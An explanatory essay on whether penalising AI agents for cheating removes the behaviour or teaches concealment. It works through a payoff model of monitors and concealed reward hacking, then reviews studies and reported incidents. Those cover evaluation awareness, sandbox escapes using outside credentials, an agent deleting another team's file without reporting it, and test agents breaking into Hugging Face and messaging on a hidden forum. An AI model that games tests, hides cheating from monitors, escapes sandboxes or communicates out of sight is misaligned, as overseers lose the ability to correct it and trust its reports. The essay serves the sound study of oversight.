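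Amazon has tried to block the AI company Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an agent that shops for its users. It also sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Amazon has its own reasons to keep rival shopping agents out, including the money it earns from showing ads to people who visit its site. But the shoppers had asked for the agent's help, so they were unlikely to push for it to stop.

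A large employer has more reason than an individual consumer to limit an agent's autonomy because it bears more of the harm. An employee may be pleased that an agent got round a security control and finished the report on time, but the employer has to pay for any resulting break-in. The employer therefore has reason to test agents before buying them and to restrict what they can do, even if its staff would prefer fewer restrictions. It has no such reason when the agent saves the company money at the expense of its customers or the public.

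## Whether correcting an AI agent removes a behaviour or hides it

Training an AI agent not to overstep may stop the behaviour, or it may lead the agent to overstep in ways that the penalty misses. In the earlier example, an agent could avoid a penalty for deleting files by emptying them instead. With a car, engineers have to design either the improvement or the evasion themselves. Toyota's engineers redesigned the RAV4 to strengthen its passenger side, and Volkswagen's programmed its diesels to recognise emissions tests.

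Much of the research on this concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its training reward or test score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2026) treats each correction as an act of selection and works out when it favours honest work and when concealment.

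### Hochberg's model

An agent faces a series of tasks, some of which nobody can complete honestly. On each task it works honestly, cheats openly, cheats in a concealed way, or reports that the task can't be done. A monitor, often another AI model, inspects its work. Hochberg counts cheating as concealed if the monitor catches it less often than open cheating, whatever the reason.

Completing a task earns a reward of 1, whether or not the agent cheated. Honest work costs the agent *e* in effort, any attempt to cheat costs *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. The monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₖ. Now suppose the developer introduces a penalty and withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches the agent. The average payoffs are

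open cheating: 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

concealed cheating: 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k*

honest work on a solvable task: 1 − *e*

An honest agent gives up on an unsolvable task and gets nothing.

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if

*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*,

which means that the penalties it avoids are worth more than the trouble of hiding. When this holds, the penalty clears cheating from the unsolvable tasks only if concealed cheating pays less than giving up:

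*d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*.

In this invented example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, *c* and *k* are both 0.1, and *e* is 0.4. The last two columns of the table show Hochberg's two remedies, which are to stop rewarding cheating and to reward true reports, here with 0.7.

| Action | No correction | Penalty when caught | No reward for cheating | Penalty, plus 0.7 for a true report |
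|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Giving up on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| True report that a task can't be done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Without correction, the agent does best by cheating openly on everything. The penalty makes honest work the best choice on tasks the agent knows it can solve. On unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating earns 0.5 and giving up earns 0, so the agent learns to conceal. To prevent this, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of concealed cheating. In Hochberg's own example, cheating and concealment reduce the agent's reward much less, and the monitor would have to catch more than 97%.

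The developer may not notice the difference. If 30% of the tasks are unsolvable and the agent cheats on every task before the penalty, the monitor flags 90% of its work. After the penalty, the agent cheats only on the unsolvable tasks and the monitor catches 30% of that cheating, so it flags 9% of all the work. Cheating has fallen from 100% of tasks to 30%, but the developer would see the same 9% if the agent were cheating openly on 10% of tasks.

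### Uncertain agents, weak monitors and larger fines

Agents often can't tell whether a task is solvable. If an agent puts the chance that a task is unsolvable at *w*, honest work yields an average reward of 0.6 × (1 − *w*), while concealed cheating yields 0.5. Concealed cheating therefore yields more once *w* passes about 17%, so the agent will also cheat on some tasks it could have done honestly.

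A weaker monitor makes this much worse. Customers' complaints can serve as a monitor if the developer trains the agent until complaints fall, as might happen after complaints about faked tests. Suppose customers notice half of the open cheating but only 5% of the concealed kind, with the other values unchanged. Open cheating then scores 0.4 and concealed cheating 0.75, compared with 0.6 for honest work. The agent therefore learns to cheat covertly on every task, including those it can reliably solve. In this model, training on customers' complaints alone works worse than training with a specialist's monitor, although both penalise open cheating.

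Companies also use customers' preferences to choose between finished models. Hochberg gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena as it prepared to release Llama 4. Users of the site vote for the answer that looks better to them, but they may not know how the model produced it.

A fine on top of the lost reward increases the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating, because open cheating is caught more often. Similarly, doubling the cost of discovery led the company in the earlier example to hide its hazard better. To stop concealment on unsolvable tasks in the first example, the fine would have to be more than 1.7 times the reward. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest work, the fine must exceed 2.5 times the reward. If it flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough. The developer can't calculate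 the right fine from the monitor's flags, because they don't show how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

Concealed cheating is usually rare when the penalty starts, so the penalty may seem to work for a while. In the basic model, this period grows only slowly as the initial share of concealed cheating shrinks. Concealed cheating takes twice as long to overtake open cheating from a starting ratio of 1 to 100 as from 1 to 10. Hochberg's simulations with a small neural network were more encouraging. When concealed cheating made up about 0.1% of the agent's initial behaviour, it had not taken over the unsolvable tasks by the end of training in 7 of 20 runs. A developer might therefore finish training before concealment spreads, but couldn't tell from the flags whether it had spread.

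### Removing the reason to cheat

Hochberg prefers to fix whatever allowed cheating to earn a reward. The developer of a coding agent can make the test files read-only and score the agent's programs on tests it never sees. If that closes every loophole, cheating takes effort and earns no reward whether or not the monitor catches it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Apple's block on the advertising identifier also didn't depend on catching apps that broke the rules.

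Closing every loophole is difficult because developers can repair only the flaws that they or their monitors find. Repeated repairs may therefore leave the agent with the cheats that nobody has found. For the flaws developers know about, repairing them is still better than a penalty alone.

The other remedy is to reward the agent for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, that reward has to be higher than the 0.5 the agent gets for concealed cheating. But a reward of 0.7 is also more than the agent gets for honest work, so if nobody checks its reports, it will report every task as impossible.

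Checking all the reports doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agent thinks a task has a 40% chance of being unsolvable, and a report that turns out to be false earns nothing. On average, a report then earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, honest work earns 0.36 and concealed cheating earns 0.5, so the agent cheats. If the developer checks only about a third of the reports, a report earns about 0.56 on average, so the agent makes one. The best share to check depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which, again, the developer doesn't know.

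The order in which the reward and the penalty are introduced may also matter. In Hochberg's simulations, concealed cheating still prevailed at the end of 50 of 100 runs when the reward for reports arrived together with the penalty, but reporting prevailed in 98 of 100 when the reward came first.

According to Hochberg, OpenAI has begun expanding its automatic graders to also reward a model for correctly pointing out that a task is broken, asking what the task means, or stopping without doing harm. OpenAI also leaves the training reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a piece of work, because a penalty might teach the model to avoid the monitors. This has a commercial drawback, because a company that keeps its monitor out of training may keep finding cheating, while a competitor that trains against its monitor can show customers fewer and fewer detected cases.

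### What the experiments support

Some experiments fit the model. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI model penalised whenever another caught it cheating still cheated after prolonged training but became harder to catch. In an experiment that Hochberg also cites, Cundy and Gleave penalised AI models for answers that a lie detector flagged. The models learned to deceive in more than 85% of their responses when the detector was less accurate, but learned to answer honestly when it was more accurate.

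Penalties can also work well when cheating is easy to catch. Researchers at Anthropic penalised blatant reward hacking during training, which prevented both the cheating and its spread into other kinds of misbehaviour. This result is consistent with Hochberg's condition that the monitor must rarely miss. If a developer faces only obvious cheating, a penalty may be enough.

Hochberg also re-analysed published results from other researchers, who had rewarded models for passing one visible coding test and kept further tests hidden. Those researchers penalised the models when a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, found signs of deception. If far more programs passed the visible test than passed all the tests, that suggests cheating, though ordinary mistakes can contribute to the gap.

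| Strength of the penalty | Training runs | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 90 | 14% |

The penalty seems to have reduced cheating on average here, and the strongest penalty reduced it most. But the probe was a poor guide to which models had improved. Of the 119 penalised models that it scored as nearly free of deception, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points, so a developer who picked a model by its probe score would often have picked a bad one.

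None of these experiments measured the detection rates and costs in the model, so they don't test its exact conditions. Hochberg writes that the model's applicability to training language models "remains untested". The model also treats detection rates as fixed, but a real agent might get better at hiding as it learns, or a developer might improve the monitor. And it has only one agent, while companies increasingly run many together.

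Groups of agents can make correction harder even without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Rejecting a cheat appears to do little if other agents can still learn from it.

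Instructions work better, but they don't eliminate the behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 records of their work. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being told not to, and some of the cheating that remained took a different form. A customer who checked only for the old form would have overestimated the improvement.

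### How to tell repair from concealment

A fall in the number of flags can't settle the question, so Hochberg proposes a second monitor that the developer uses neither in training nor in choosing which version to release. Suppose it catches 90% of open cheating, like the first, but 60% of concealed cheating instead of 30%. In the earlier example, the first monitor flagged 9% of the work after the penalty. If the agent is cheating openly on 10% of tasks, the second monitor will also flag 9%. If it is concealing its cheating on 30% of tasks, the second monitor will flag 18%. The difference is

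(0.6 − 0.3) × 30% = 9 percentage points.

If cheating has stopped, both monitors flag nothing and there is no difference.

The test can miss concealment or report it where there is none. An agent that has become hard for one monitor to catch may be equally hard for the other, so the two agree even though the cheating continues. The second monitor may also raise more false alarms than the first, which would look like concealment. Someone has to check both monitors against cases where it is already known whether the agent cheated.

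An agent that recognises when it is being tested can evade any number of monitors. Hochberg recalls an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher, Ofria, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stopped copying themselves while it lasted. When he disguised the test, they evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time. He contained them by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in its normal environment.

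These organisms had no goals and did not understand tests. Language models can explicitly recognise many tests, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the model was less likely to break out of sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test agents. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox to see what the model would do. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%.

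This is a large improvement in the kind of behaviour that worries customers. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it may be in a test.

A model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore had an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during behavioural audits, and had another model score the results. According to findings quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

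A pessimistic assumption is that Mythos 5.2 never oversteps when it suspects a test and otherwise oversteps as often as Mythos 5 did, in 39% of scenarios. In that case, if it suspected a test 43% of the time, it would overstep in about 22% of scenarios, far more than 3.1%. Suspicion of testing would explain the whole improvement only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92% of scenarios.

That is possible. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But it may have considered this without acting on it, and the 43%, the 96% and the 3.1% come from different sets of tests. Most likely, Anthropic reduced the behaviour, but by less than the fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests.

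cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic tells Claude that it may say when it suspects a test but should behave the same either way. The company could check this by comparing how often the model oversteps in sandbox runs where its internal activity shows suspicion and in runs where it doesn't. If the rates are equal, the awareness is probably harmless. The comparison would be imperfect, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also give the model more incentive to overstep.

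The internal readings may also miss some suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evidence from ordinary work would be stronger, because the model has less reason to suspect a test there. A monitor that had no part in training could check a random sample of real jobs for the use of outside credentials, and the METR staff inside Anthropic might be able to verify the count. If the rate in real work were also about a tenth of the old one, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had removed only the visible sign.

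### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Anthropic's figures come from its own tests of its own models, while the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security start-up Gray Swan, compares companies. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

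| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Differences this large show that a capable agent need not cheat often. The rates also let a business compare agents' cheating before it buys, which it could not do by trying each one for a week.

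Gray Swan's results give Anthropic's figures some support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with extra safeguards against misuse in Fable. So two organisations using different tests both found low rates of misbehaviour in this model. If Anthropic had only taught it to pass one test, Gray Swan would probably have found more cheating. But the tests measured different behaviour, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the other.

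Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that companies can't train on them, but an agent might still notice that a situation looks artificial. A low rate could also mean that the agent cheats in ways Gray Swan's method doesn't detect. NIST, the American standards agency, found similar limits in its own search for cheating in old test records. It asks readers to treat its figures as a count of what its tool detected, not as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

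One cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, shows the size of this problem. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs. In his own audit, cheating occurred in 37.1% of successful attempts where the model had not been told not to cheat. The figures cover different models and count different things, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Still, a buyer who had relied on the lower figure would have seen little reason to worry about cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

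Planting opportunities to cheat can make such counts more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable cheats into a set of programming tasks, so that a program can record whether an agent has used one without relying on the judgement of a person or another model. If a model had a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios but often took the planted cheats, Gray Swan's method was probably missing something. A low rate on both would be better evidence of repair, although planted cheats can't reveal an agent that cheats only in other ways.

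The December 2026 rates may be more informative than later ones. Companies could not have trained their models to do well on a ranking that didn't yet exist, though they may have used similar tests of their own. Now that the ranking is public, a low place on it may reduce a company's sales. Carmakers in the same position strengthened the side of the car that the institute crashed. Gray Swan can make such narrow fixes harder by regularly replacing its scenarios, and can look for them by comparing each model's results on old and new ones. A model that has improved only on the old scenarios should do noticeably worse on the new ones.

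In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat in training could also misbehave in other ways. But good behaviour on a small task doesn't show that a model will behave well when the stakes are higher, because there may be little to gain from cheating on the small task, or the task may be recognisable as a test.

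### Who noticed the July intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew where the attack came from. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) points out that the announcement still described the AI model behind the attack as unknown. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

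OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had detected and investigated unexpected behaviour by the models. But according to Hochberg, OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own agents only after Hugging Face's announcement. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace the earlier signs it missed back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board.

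The victim was therefore the first to tell the public. It had the skill to detect the attack and a reason to announce it, whereas a small business with no security staff might have noticed nothing. OpenAI was open about the incident afterwards. It published a long account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and cooperated with outside investigators. Its customers could consider all this when choosing an agent, but only because the victim had made the attack public.

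It is unclear whether many customers left. The incident didn't damage their files, and it happened in a test with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so a customer could reasonably have decided that the product was no more dangerous than before. Even a fall in subscriptions would be hard to interpret without knowing what competitors had released that month. OpenAI did pause some training and postpone its largest planned training run, at what it described as a significant cost. Hochberg stresses that these steps were voluntary and followed a public breach.

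Customers have less evidence to judge an agent by when only its developer knows what it did. In September 2026 journalists revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a little-known German wiki forum and had been exchanging messages on it. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this for weeks. Hochberg wants developers to report such incidents to an independent body and explain how they corrected the agent. Developers would state whether they penalised the behaviour or removed the reward for it, and whether an independent monitor later confirmed that the behaviour had stopped. No existing body seems to have both the access and the authority to collect these reports from every developer.
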